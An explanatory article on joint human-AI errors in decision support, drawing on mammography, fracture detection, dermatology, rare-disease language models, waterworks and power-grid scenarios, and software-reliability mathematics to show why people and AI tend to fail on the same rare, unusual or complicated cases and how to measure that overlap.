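# Joint human and AI errors on rare, unusual or overly complicated incidents in decision support

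## What a joint error is and which incidents produce it

In decision support, an AI system gives advice, options or warnings and a person makes the decision. Radiologists and operators in process plants, power networks and water networks work this way. The usual argument for it is that people and AI make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. A joint error is a case where this fails because both the person and the AI are wrong, whether or not they give the same wrong answer.

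Breast screening is an everyday example. Since March 2024, radiologists at Johns Hopkins, an American university hospital, have read screening mammograms with Transpara, a commercial AI tool. The software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 98, sorts it into low, intermediate or elevated risk, and marks suspicious spots. One radiologist looks at the images and the marks and decides whether to call the woman back, without being bound by the software's advice.

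### The four outcomes

In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) followed 24,427 of these examinations for at least a year and counted 205 cancers. Each cancer falls into one of four categories.

| | AI marked the cancer | AI did not mark the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist found it | 172 (both right) | 15 (only the person right) |
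| Radiologist missed it | 3 (only the AI right) | 15 (both wrong) |

The 172 need no repair. In 15 cases the radiologist's own reading made up for a missing marker, and in three a marker sat on the cancer and a second look might have saved the day. The last 15 are the joint errors, and there a reviewer who compares the two opinions has no correct one to pick. In eight of them the software gave a low score; in the other seven it marked a different part of the breast, so the two were wrong in different ways. (The radiologists had the markers in front of them when they decided, so the table describes assisted decisions, and it leaves out false alarms, which would need a table of their own.)

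The general rule is simple arithmetic. Imagine a perfect chooser, who always takes the right answer when either party has it. The chooser's accuracy is

Pr(AI right) + Pr(person right, AI wrong) = 1 − Pr(both wrong).

Better reviewers and better rules for whom to believe can help a team pick the right answer more often, but only when the person or the model has given one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for one pairing of people and model, at least one of the two was right on 78.0% of 3,957 judgement tasks. Both were wrong on the other 22%.

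Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a person and an AI that exchange information may arrive at an answer neither proposed at first. This can correct a joint error when a diagnosis has a dozen candidates. It helps much less on a yes-or-no question, because if both are wrong they have given the same answer, and their error looks like agreement.

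The benefit comes from the middle two boxes. Complementarity means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone, which Ferrario and colleagues write as a team loss smaller than min(person's loss, AI's loss). This is a modest standard, since two poor performers can meet it by doing slightly better together, and nobody can compute it until the true answers are known. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows mathematically that complementarity also depends on how the person's and the AI's errors overlap. In mammography, these errors differ to some extent. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* compared cancers that only one of the two had missed, and found a median size of 9 mm for those the AI missed and 21 mm for those the human readers missed.

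Some joint errors occur because the image lacks the evidence that any reader, human or AI, would need, however expert. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the original images of 46 cancers that had surfaced between two screening rounds. They classed 19 of the 46 as negative even though they knew that a cancer had followed. At Johns Hopkins, too, half of the 18 cancers that radiologists missed were found by magnetic resonance imaging. Such cases call for a different imaging method, because more training for the radiologists or the AI would not help.

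### What an AI system has to go on

A model learns from examples called training data, and its reliability on other cases depends on how closely they resemble those examples. A case unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution. A model's confidence is its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. This estimate comes from the same learned patterns as the answer, so it can be high even when the case does not fit those patterns. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls many learned systems "especially brittle" when their training sets do not match the setting where people use them.

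Osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones fragile, affects about one person in 10,000, and bones that have broken and healed many times look odd on an X-ray. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, tested a commercial fracture detector on such X-rays. Its developers had developed it with more than 600,000 radiographs, but had not trained it specifically on patients with fragile bones. It was right on 74.8% of examinations, compared with 90.1% in an earlier study of adults. The two studies had different patients and the newer one had no control group, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the disease lowers the detector's accuracy.

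The radiologists in that study scored 83.4% alone and 90.7% with the detector's output. Part of that gain may come from practice, since they read the same images twice. Still, an AI can be useful even on cases it is poorly equipped to handle. In this study, the radiologists tended to see too many fractures and the detector too few, and its negative results led them to drop false alarms.

### Rare, unusual and overly complicated incidents

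In a hypothetical control room at a town's waterworks, two operators run the water treatment, and an AI system trained on eleven years of plant logs recommends chemical doses and valve settings.

A rare incident is one of a known kind that happens too seldom for most people or models to have learned it well. For example, suppose a toxic algal bloom reaches the intake of a water treatment works. The works had a bloom nine years ago and the manual has a page on it, but neither operator on shift has seen one and the logs contain only one example.

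An unusual incident fits none of the kinds that people train on or that the AI's data contain. For example, suppose a lorry overturns upstream of a water treatment plant and spills a new fire retardant. The retardant reacts with the treatment chemicals so that the meters show clearer water while the treatment is failing. Nobody has trained for this, and nothing in the logs resembles it.

In an overly complicated incident, each part may be familiar, but the combination exceeds what the person and the AI can work out in the time available. Suppose that during a winter storm a pump trips while one filter is out for cleaning, a data link starts delivering readings four minutes late, and the neighbouring town asks for emergency water. The operators have handled each of these many times, and the logs contain many examples of them. But restarting the pump overloads the remaining filters, slowing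 the flow drains the reservoir, and the late readings make it unclear which of the two is happening. The reservoir will last twenty minutes.

In *Human capability to cope with unexpected events*, a report for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Paries and Somvang (2017) similarly sort threats by what people are ignorant of. The algal bloom involves ignorance of *when*, since everyone knows that blooms happen, while the retardant involves ignorance of *what*. The storm comes closest to their third kind, ignorance of *why*, in which people know the phenomenon but cannot connect it to a model that explains it.

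An older scheme, by the sociologist Ron Westrum, classifies threats by the kind of response they allow. Hollnagel (2008) summarises its three classes in *From regular threats to unexampled events*. Regular threats occur often enough for a system to learn a standard response. Irregular threats, such as the Apollo 13 accident, are imaginable but too numerous and varied for each to have a standard response. Unexampled events, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001, are beyond anything the organisation has experienced. The bloom would fall somewhere between the first two classes, because it has a standard response on paper that hardly anyone has practised.

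The three kinds of incident are worth keeping apart because money spent on one may do nothing for another. Data and preparation help with rare incidents. The waterworks can collect records of blooms from other works, simulate more of them for the model, and drill the operators. Paries and Somvang cite a 2005 NASA report on emergencies that pilots had reported voluntarily. Crews handled over 86% of "textbook" emergencies (those with a checklist) well, but only about 7% of the others. Voluntary reports are a skewed sample, and emergencies without checklists may simply be harder, but a gap that large still makes a strong case for including checklists in the manual.

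No one can write that page for the retardant, because if somebody had thought of it, it would have been a rare incident. RAND, an American research organisation, studied how professionals respond to surprise and found that planning for specific events is almost impossible in highly chaotic settings, so practitioners use a general-purpose framework instead. In a control room, that means having ways to notice that something does not fit, to gain time, and to fall back on an action that is tolerably safe even when nobody understands the incident. The two remedies can also conflict. Paries and Somvang report evidence that the more people train to follow set patterns in anticipated situations, the more an unanticipated one may destabilise them.

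Overly complicated incidents are difficult partly because familiar disturbances can combine in so many ways. Twenty disturbances make 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 sets of four, even ignoring the order in which they arrive. Another year of logs will contain only a handful of these combinations. Even the right data may not help, because in some crises cause and effect become clear only afterwards, as *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) notes in its discussion of critical infrastructure.

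The other difficulty is a lack of time. The National Academies propose measuring how long an AI system takes to resolve its uncertainty as a fraction of the time available, and want that fraction to stay far below one. The same measure works for the operators. In the storm, the fraction is above one for both the AI system and the operators, and the quickest way to lower it is to remove part of the problem, for instance by refusing the neighbouring town's request.

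### Two ways to a joint error

On any incident, the person and the AI can both end up wrong in two ways. Each may get the case wrong separately, so that the person would have been wrong even without the AI. Or the person may follow the AI's wrong advice when they would have been right alone.

Pauling and colleagues illustrate the second route with an X-ray of a 15-year-old boy who had three fractures in and around the left thigh bone. Most of the radiologists had found one fracture unaided, and a few had found the other two. The detector marked none, and on the second reading some radiologists withdrew their correct findings. This effect can be large. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, the miss rate was 2.7% without AI and 20.7–33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality.

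Separate failures can be related, but engineers often treat them as independent. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) describes layer of protection analysis, a standard method in the chemical industry that multiplies the failure probabilities of successive safeguards, both human and automatic. If four safeguards fail with probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, the calculated accident rate is one in ten million demands. This calculation is valid only if the failure of one safeguard does not change the reliability of the others.

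The Johns Hopkins figures allow a quick check of that condition. The AI left 30 of the 205 cancers unmarked, and the radiologists missed 18. If the two kinds of miss had been unrelated, both would have missed about 2.6 cancers (205 × 30/205 × 18/205), but both missed 15. Some of the excess were probably cancers that no one could have seen, and others may have been missed because radiologists took the absence of a marker as reassurance. These counts can't be used to separate the two causes, because nobody recorded what the radiologists would have decided without the software.

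When researchers record people's decisions both with and without AI advice, they can start to tell the routes to a joint error apart. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists drew diagnoses from 500 brain-scan reports with and without the language model DeepSeek-R1. They were wrong both times on 10 cases. With the model's support they changed their answer on 128, and 104 of those changes were correct and 24 wrong, so on balance the advice helped a good deal. A log of final decisions alone would show 34 errors, but not that 24 of them appeared only after the radiologists had seen the advice. An organisation needs to know which route is more common, because sending hard cases to someone with different knowledge helps with errors that people make even without advice, while errors that appear only after advice call for a change in how and when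 people see it.

### Expertise is relative

Whether the person and the AI "lack expertise" depends on the case class, the model and the staff. A case class is a group of cases of similar difficulty for the person and for the AI. At Johns Hopkins, women who have had breast surgery and women who carry a metal clip from an earlier biopsy form different classes from other women, although the software and the radiologists are the same. Ambinder and colleagues found that the AI scored about 90% of cancers as intermediate or elevated risk in all three groups. But among examinations with an elevated score, cancer was present in 13.6% of those of women with neither history, 5.5% of those after surgery and 4.9% of those with a clip. A radiologist who has learned from the majority how seriously to take an elevated score will therefore tend to take it too seriously in the other two groups.

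Whether an AI miss becomes a joint error depends as much on the staff. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, consultants and residents read mammograms that an AI system had also read. Cancers that the human reader caught and the AI missed made up 20.7% of consultants' disagreements with the AI, but only 11.6% of junior residents'. The same AI miss is therefore more likely to become a joint error on a night shift of juniors than on a day shift of consultants, and a test run with consultants would not reveal this difference.

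The model is the part most likely to change without anyone noticing. Ferrario and colleagues observe that researchers understand little about how well complementarity survives an update, and the National Academies had already called for studies that follow teams across software updates. An update can raise average accuracy and still do harm, because staff who have learned where the old version fails will keep double-checking those cases while the new version fails on others. A finding about joint errors should therefore be reported with the model version, staff and class of cases it applies to, and tested again for each new version.

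## Why people and AI fail on the same cases

At Johns Hopkins, the radiologists and the software missed the same cancers far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. Errors overlap whenever the cases that are hard for the person also tend to be hard for the AI. Some cases are hard for both because both learned from the same records, with the same gaps. Others come up too rarely for either to learn them well, or combine more faults than either can work through in time.

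### The same records

Medical students and image classifiers learn skin disease from much the same pictures. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found too few images of dark skin in textbooks, specialist training and machine-learning data. Lyme disease often appears as a bull's-eye rash, which is red or pink on light skin but may be brown, black, purple or off-white on dark skin. A dermatologist collecting test images for the study could not find enough of Lyme disease on dark skin, or of secondary syphilis on light skin, and had to add some from personal teaching materials.

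Their experiment involved 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries. The doctors looked at photographs from a set of 364, covering 46 diseases, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. If an AI system suggested a different diagnosis, they could then ignore it, add it to their list or put it first. Some doctors, chosen at random, received suggestions from a real classifier that was right on 47% of the images. The others received suggestions from a version in which the researchers had corrected enough errors to raise its accuracy to 84%.

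Working without the AI from a single photograph and no medical history, dermatologists listed the right disease for 38% of images and primary-care doctors for 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin, although for dermatologists the gap was statistically clear only in their first choice of diagnosis. Lack of exposure to dark skin probably explains some of this difference. Among primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients, the gap was seven points, and two thirds of all primary-care doctors said their training on darker skin had been insufficient. But for dermatologists, the mix of patients made no reliable difference.

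Unlike the doctors, the classifier was about as accurate on dark skin as on light skin, with 58% and 56% of images right on the eight diseases that made up most of the test. Groh and colleagues had trained it on 31,219 deliberately diverse images because audits had found systematic errors on dark skin in other dermatology models. The experiment is therefore evidence that doctors have a gap in their knowledge of disease on dark skin, which many models share, and that training on diverse images can close it in a model.

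Doctors using the model were still less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, even though the model's own gap had been closed. With the real classifier's suggestions, first-choice accuracy on the eight diseases rose from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care doctors. But the suggestions also widened the primary-care doctors' gap between light and dark skin by five percentage points. The researchers tentatively suggest that the AI prompted these doctors to consider alternatives, and that they knew too little about dark skin to rule out the wrong ones.

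The doctors and the classifier did appear to share a different weakness, which was atypical presentations of a disease. Three dermatologists reviewed the images that doctors had found easiest and hardest, and thought the easy ones looked like classic presentations and the hard ones looked atypical. Specialists who examined the classifier found that the images it got right were also often classic presentations. This is an impression from selected images, not a count of shared errors, but it fits what we would expect if textbooks and image collections both favour typical examples.

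A gap in the records can also perpetuate itself. Doctors in the experiment were less likely to order a biopsy for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a life-threatening cancer, when the patient had dark skin. If hospitals record this cancer only after a biopsy, the cases that doctors fail to suspect will be missing from later textbooks and training sets.

Wrong labels cause similar problems. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of pneumonia, which experts define loosely and diagnose inconsistently, so a model has no reliable ground truth to learn from. Consistent mistakes are harder to spot than inconsistent ones. Suppose experts review 1,000 chest X-rays and label 40 cases of pneumonia as healthy because they all show the same unfamiliar pattern. A model that copies the experts perfectly will miss the same 40 cases and score 100%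 when tested against the experts' labels.

An evaluation that uses human decisions as the answer key counts mistakes shared by people and AI as successes. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026) reviews 29 studies of AI and tumour boards, the panels of specialists who plan cancer treatment. The AI's recommendations agreed with the boards' in 62–76% of cases, and Liu, Wang and He warn that agreement does not make a recommendation correct. Finding the shared mistakes requires evidence from outside the record that both the AI and the people used, such as a biopsy, the patient's later health or an inspection of the failed pump.

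A model also has weaknesses of its own. Challen and colleagues describe a system for reading eye scans that worked well with one scanner but not with another. An eye specialist may not have the same trouble, and can then act as a safeguard.

### Too little practice

The waterworks operators from the earlier examples may once have known how to handle an algal bloom, but whether they still do depends on how often they have used that knowledge. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation takes away this practice while leaving people responsible for the emergencies that require it.

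Part of what operators lose without practice is manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, in a few moves. Someone out of practice overshoots, corrects too far and makes the process swing around the target. It is then hard to tell whether the original fault or the operator's corrections caused a swing.

Knowledge fades as well, because how quickly people recall something depends on how often they use it. Classroom theory does not make up for this, since people understand little of it without practice and remember even less. Operators who only watch an automatic system also lose track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to learn the state of the plant, but operators who have to take over in an emergency do not have that time.

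Her central point is that operators need more skill as their own skill declines. An operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, so the task requires more skill than average. Designers also automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the ones they could not work out how to automate. This same division of tasks produces joint errors in decision support. If the AI handles common cases well and people come to rely on it, they get little practice at reasoning for themselves, which they most need to do in the cases the AI can't handle.

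Bainbridge wrote mainly about automatic controllers in process plants. Someone who still makes every decision should lose skill more slowly than someone who watches a machine make them. But she also discussed computers that give advice, and observed that following the advice gives the operator no practice in "being 'intelligent'". Her paper is an argument that draws on earlier studies, so managers cannot use it to estimate how many months of AI support it takes for a skill to fade, or how much training would offset the loss.

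### Why searchers miss rare targets

People can also miss a rare thing they know well. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on radiologists by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory.

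The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible in the images. All six laboratory readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory readers knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. One would expect that to make them less careful, but they missed fewer cancers.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to study what changes when targets are rare. They distinguished sensitivity, which is how well a searcher can tell a target from its surroundings, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the searcher requires before reporting one. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted towards reporting no target by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity did not change reliably.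 Professional searchers did no better than novices in this respect.

Feedback after every case made the shift larger, probably because most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find when targets are rare. The average shift may be somewhat too high, because smaller studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. The effect also does not appear in every study. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses of rare lesions, even among novices, but suggests that its task may have been too easy.

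These experiments used targets in images, and in most of them the targets appeared 2–5% of the time. An incident that occurs once in nine years is far rarer. People must also diagnose a control-room fault, not just spot it, so the size of the effect in control rooms is unknown.

The shift has a good reason behind it, and the same reason applies to a model. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing the evidence = odds beforehand × strength of the evidence.

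Suppose a shadow on a scan is 20 times as likely when cancer is present as when it is absent. If half of all scans show cancer, the shadow raises the probability of cancer to 95%, but if 1% do, the shadow raises it to only 17%. A radiologist and a model that have both learned this low rate will lean towards "no cancer". They will usually be right, but they will tend to miss the same rare cancers, the ones that look ambiguous.

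A missed case can be harmful enough to justify acting on a probability of 17%. Challen and colleagues describe a comparison where dermatologists erred on the side of caution with moles that might be malignant, while the AI was less cautious. They recommend training models on the harm caused by missed diagnoses and false alarms, as well as on the right answers.

### What a few examples do to a model

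Even if developers get those costs right, a model may not learn to recognise the rare class at all. Training adjusts a model step by step to lower its average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are across the training examples. One can write this as a sum over classes:

average loss = Σ (share of the class in the data) × (average loss on that class).

Suppose 10 of 10,000 scans show a rare tumour. The model gets those 10 badly wrong, with a loss of 3 on each, and has a loss of 0.050 on each of the others. The rare tumour contributes 0.001 × 3 = 0.003 to the average loss, so learning it perfectly would lower the average by 0.003. Reducing the loss on ordinary scans from 0.050 to 0.046 would lower it by almost 0.004. A tiny improvement on cases the model already handles well can therefore lower the average more than completely fixing its worst failure. A model that misses all 10 tumours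 can still be right on 99.9% of the scans.

Models usually learn from small batches of examples. With random batches of 32 examples, about 97% of batches would contain none of the rare tumours. *Long-Tailed Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) describes how common classes fill most of each batch and dominate the gradient, which is the direction and size of the next adjustment to the model.

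A usual remedy for this problem, according to the survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), is to weight each class by the inverse of its frequency. Each rare-tumour scan would then count 999 times as much as an ordinary one, but the developers would still have only ten rare-tumour scans. *Class-Aware Universum Inspired Re-Balance Learning for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that repeating rare examples increases their influence on the model but barely changes the direction of that influence, because the copies add no variety. The model may learn to recognise those ten scans and still miss the tumour in an eleventh patient. Rebalancing can also give the rare cases too much weight, and the model then tends to over-diagnose the rare condition unless someone corrects for it.

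People have an advantage on rare cases because they can learn from an explanation. A radiologist who has read one good page about a rare tumour may recognise it the first time they see it, whereas an image classifier cannot read the page. But as Bainbridge argued, people have to retain that knowledge through years of not using it.

### More combinations than anyone has met

Practice and extra data help less when the difficulty comes from how faults combine. A plant with 100 components has 100 possible single faults, 4,950 possible pairs of simultaneous faults (100 × 99 / 2), and 161,700 possible triples (100 × 99 × 98 / 6).

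Suppose the plant had a double fault every week and a triple fault every month, which would be a terrible record. After eleven years, its logs would contain 572 double faults and 132 triple faults. Even if no combination repeated, these would cover only 12% of the possible pairs and less than 0.1% of the possible triples. The operators and the model would both have to work out almost every triple fault from what they knew about simpler ones.

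People who can deal with individual faults can often deal with combinations of them. If a broken lamp and a leaking tap are unrelated, anyone who can deal with each can deal with both, so the raw count of combinations exaggerates the difficulty. It depends on how many combinations contain faults that interact. If only one triple in 50 did, there would still be 3,234 to know about, and nobody could tell from the logs which ones they were. An operator who adds up the effects of the separate faults will get these wrong, and so will a model that has seen the faults only separately.

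Power-grid engineers partly avoid the need for experience by calculating what would happen if equipment failed. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, explain that operators check whether the grid stays within its limits with everything working and with up to *k* elements out of service. Typically *k* is 1, probably because the number of combinations grows so quickly. If one simulation took a second, checking 100 elements one at a time would take under two minutes, checking every pair about 83 minutes, and checking every triple about 45 hours. A faster computer helps, but someone must still find a remedy for each dangerous combination, and the number of possible actions also grows with the size of the network.

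Meanwhile, the time to act runs out. Mussi and colleagues define the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a line will disconnect itself at 14:20 and the remedy takes 12 minutes, even a perfect answer after 14:08 is too late.

In one study that Liu and colleagues reviewed, AI and a tumour board agreed on 91.1% of 179 patients with colon cancer when the only choice was whether to give further treatment after surgery. With three options, agreement fell to 70.4%. It was also lower for patients aged 70 or over, for those in poorer general health and for those with several risk factors. These figures don't establish who was right, but they show that the AI and the board disagreed more often when there were more factors to consider. Such cases may have no well-established answer for either to have learned.

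*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens to AI advice when alarms accumulate. In the study, 47 students ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three scenarios of 15–18 minutes each. All had written procedures on the screen. One group also had an AI panel that showed the likely cause of a fault, sometimes before any alarm, and recommended steps and exact control settings.

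Two of the scenarios involved a pressure problem in a tank. The third began with a failed temperature control. Adjusting the cooling water by hand did not solve the problem, and a supervisor sent out a field operator. While the operator worked on the fault, the student had to keep the reactor from overheating as more alarms came in. Even students with the AI then found it difficult to recover the plant and to follow the recommended settings precisely. Across the scenarios, the AI group reacted faster and had fewer alarms but understood the situation less well. The two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant.

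The researchers designed the scenarios so that the AI's recommendations would be close to ideal, but in the third scenario the students were unable to use them. This is different from a joint error, but it removes a protection against one, because an operator with no attention to spare cannot use good advice to correct a mistake. The evidence is thin, because the participants knew little about chemical engineering and the paper contradicts itself on which group performed better overall. Experienced operators might cope with many more alarms before becoming overloaded.

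### Rare conditions that AI has read about

Large language models learn from an enormous body of text, so what is rare for a person is often not rare for the AI. The argument about infrequency has so far assumed that it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* reports that there are more than 7,000 recognised rare diseases and that patients wait four to eight years on average for a diagnosis. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* notes that most clinicians may meet only a few such cases in a career. A language model may have been trained on hundreds of descriptions of a disease that a given doctor will never see.

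*RareLens* (2026) tested a specialised system on 8,567 cases of rare disease. Using the patient's history from a first visit, the system included the right disease among its top five suggestions in 79.6% of cases. With laboratory and imaging results from a follow-up visit, the figure was 96.1%. Few doctors could match that across so many diseases, so the AI can supply knowledge of these conditions that the doctor lacks.

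The same test also compared the system with 11 language models from several developers. Among the cases that at least ten of those models got wrong at the first visit, the new system ranked the right disease first in only 15.3%. Some of these cases may have been impossible to diagnose without further tests. But a second opinion from another company's model is still of little use if that model fails on the same patients.

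Performance also depends on how a case is written up. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) criticised earlier tests for using idealised case studies and built a test from the records of 145 real hospital patients. The leading models of the time did poorly on it. In a published case report, part of the diagnostic work is already done, because the writer knew the answer and chose the relevant details. Hospital notes mix the telling symptom with many other details. The models may well have contained the relevant medical knowledge but failed to recognise the diseases from such notes, and newer models may do better.

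The language of the documentation can also affect which cases a model gets wrong. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses* describes a case in which a Chinese-language version of Llama correctly identified a form of inherited deafness that the English version and ChatGPT-4o missed. The gene responsible is a common cause of deafness in China, where prenatal screening is widespread and there is a lot about it online. This is only one case, but it illustrates that whether a condition is rare for a model depends on whose records the model was trained on.

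There is also a theoretical reason to separate well-documented rare cases from other rare cases. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) considers facts that no rule can predict, which a model can know only by having read them. It assumes the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things are true. Before further training to correct the problem, such a model will make false statements at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the facts of some kind appear only once, the error rate will be around a fifth. The paper finds no statistical reason for such errors on facts that appear more often. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns that support the predicted link between facts that appear once and errors. A model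 can avoid some of these errors by saying that it does not know, but it still lacks the fact.

The share of things seen exactly once is also useful outside language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains that Alan Turing used it to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If a waterworks has logged 2,000 incidents and 60 of them are the only one of their kind, the next incident has about a 3% chance of being of a kind missing from the log. This estimate holds only while conditions stay similar to those in the log.

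Whether a case is well documented depends on the type of AI. Doctors have described osteogenesis imperfecta thoroughly, but the fracture detector that Pauling and colleagues tested had learned from X-rays, not textbooks. At the waterworks, one model's training data can cover an incident that another's doesn't. The table also includes a valve that sticks in frost, a quirk that one fitter knew about but never wrote down.

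| Incident | Operators on shift | Model trained on plant logs | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic algal bloom | A page in the manual | One example | Many published accounts |
| Valve that sticks in frost | Nothing, unless the fitter is there | A few unexplained readings | Nothing |
| New fire retardant in the river | Nothing | Nothing | General chemistry, but no account of this product |

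The objection therefore holds for the bloom. A language model could help the AI handle a rare incident well, provided that the operators can check its advice and have time to use it. The objection fails for the valve, and industry probably has many cases like it. People often don't write down local knowledge, and companies do not always share what goes wrong. Bainbridge remarked in 1983 that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them. Synthetic cases can only partly make up for missing records. About two thirds of the training cases for the rare-disease model in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) are synthetic. Such cases can add variety to what doctors have already described, but they cannot reveal a symptom that nobody has recorded.

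The retardant falls between the two. Nobody has written about its effect on the treatment works, but a capable model or a good chemist might work it out from chemistry within minutes. They would first need to know that a lorry had overturned upstream and what it was carrying. They could not learn this from reading, so somebody would have to telephone the waterworks.

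## How to measure joint error

A waterworks may know how often its operators and its AI system are each wrong without knowing how often both are wrong on the same incident. If each errs on 10% of incidents, both could be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 10% of them. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, but that is correct only if the errors are independent. When the operators and the AI have the same gaps in their records, or struggle with the same combinations of faults, the true figure will be higher than 1%.

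### Why multiplying the two error rates fails

Software engineers faced the problem of joint error long before designers of decision support systems did. To make a critical program more reliable, they had several teams write it separately and ran the versions in parallel, hoping that they would seldom fail together. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that the versions can fail together even if the teams never communicate.

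They gave each input *x* a difficulty θ(*x*). This is the share of programs that would fail on *x*, out of all the programs that programmers might write for the task. Two programs picked independently both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Taking the average over the inputs that arrive gives

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the product of the two failure rates. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all the inputs that occur are equally difficult. In practice some inputs are harder than others, so the programs fail together at a higher rate than this product. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

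Multiplying individual failure rates can give an estimate of joint failure that is far too low when a few rare cases cause most of the failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give an invented example with five possible inputs in *Modelling software design diversity*. One input makes up 99% of demands, and every version of the program handles it correctly. The other four make up the remaining 1%, and the chance that a version fails on them ranges from 10% to 70%. A single version then fails on 0.58% of demands, and two versions fail together on 0.37%. Multiplying the single-version rate by itself gives 0.0034%, which is about 110 times too low.

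Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by different methods, so that an input can be hard for one program and easy for the other. The same mathematics fits a person and an AI. Let *h*(*x*) be the chance that the person is wrong on case *x*, and *a*(*x*) the chance that the AI is. Each is an average plus a deviation for that case: *h*(*x*) = *H* + *u*(*x*) and *a*(*x*) = *A* + *v*(*x*). If the person decides without seeing the AI's answer, the chance that both are wrong on case *x* is

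*h*(*x*) × *a*(*x*) = *HA* + *H v*(*x*) + *A u*(*x*) + *u*(*x*) *v*(*x*).

The two middle terms vanish in the average over all cases, because deviations from an average cancel out. What remains is

Pr(both wrong) = *HA* + average of *u*(*x*) *v*(*x*).

The last term is the covariance between a case's difficulty for the person and its difficulty for the AI. It is positive if cases that are hard for the person also tend to be hard for the AI.

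Nobody can observe *h*(*x*) for a single incident, because the incident happens only once and the person gets it either right or wrong. But the covariance can also be calculated from results, as the share of cases on which both the person and the AI were wrong minus the product of their error rates. This formula holds even if the person saw the AI's advice first, although the covariance then includes the effect of the advice.

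### When the covariance is negative

Suppose half the incidents at the waterworks are stuck sensors and half are slow drifts in water quality. Operators are good at spotting stuck sensors because they can hear a pump running when the screen shows it has stopped. The AI is good at spotting slow drifts because it compares readings over weeks.

| | Operator wrong | AI wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
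| Stuck sensors | 5% | 25% | 1.25% |
| Slow drifts | 25% | 5% | 1.25% |
| All incidents | 15% | 15% | 1.25% |

Multiplying the overall error rates gives 2.25%, so the covariance is minus one percentage point, and the human and AI are both wrong less often than they would be if their errors were independent. If the AI were instead bad at slow drifts and good at stuck sensors, like the human, its overall error rate would still be 15%, but both would be wrong on 3.25% of incidents. A test that reported only the two overall error rates could not distinguish these cases.

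A negative covariance therefore needs a reason why cases that are hard for one party are easy for the other, such as a different source of information. Negative covariance seems to be uncommon. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million test cases. Simultaneous failures were clearly more frequent than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. The one negative correlation they mention comes from a study with deliberately planted errors, which they call "rather a contrived one". They see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, so the covariance has to be measured.

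A second opinion can still help when the covariance is positive. When the researchers combined the 27 versions in threes and took the majority answer, the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. The partner's error rate also matters. A partner with very different errors can still be a bad choice if it errs so often that it also fails on most of the cases the first decision-maker gets wrong.

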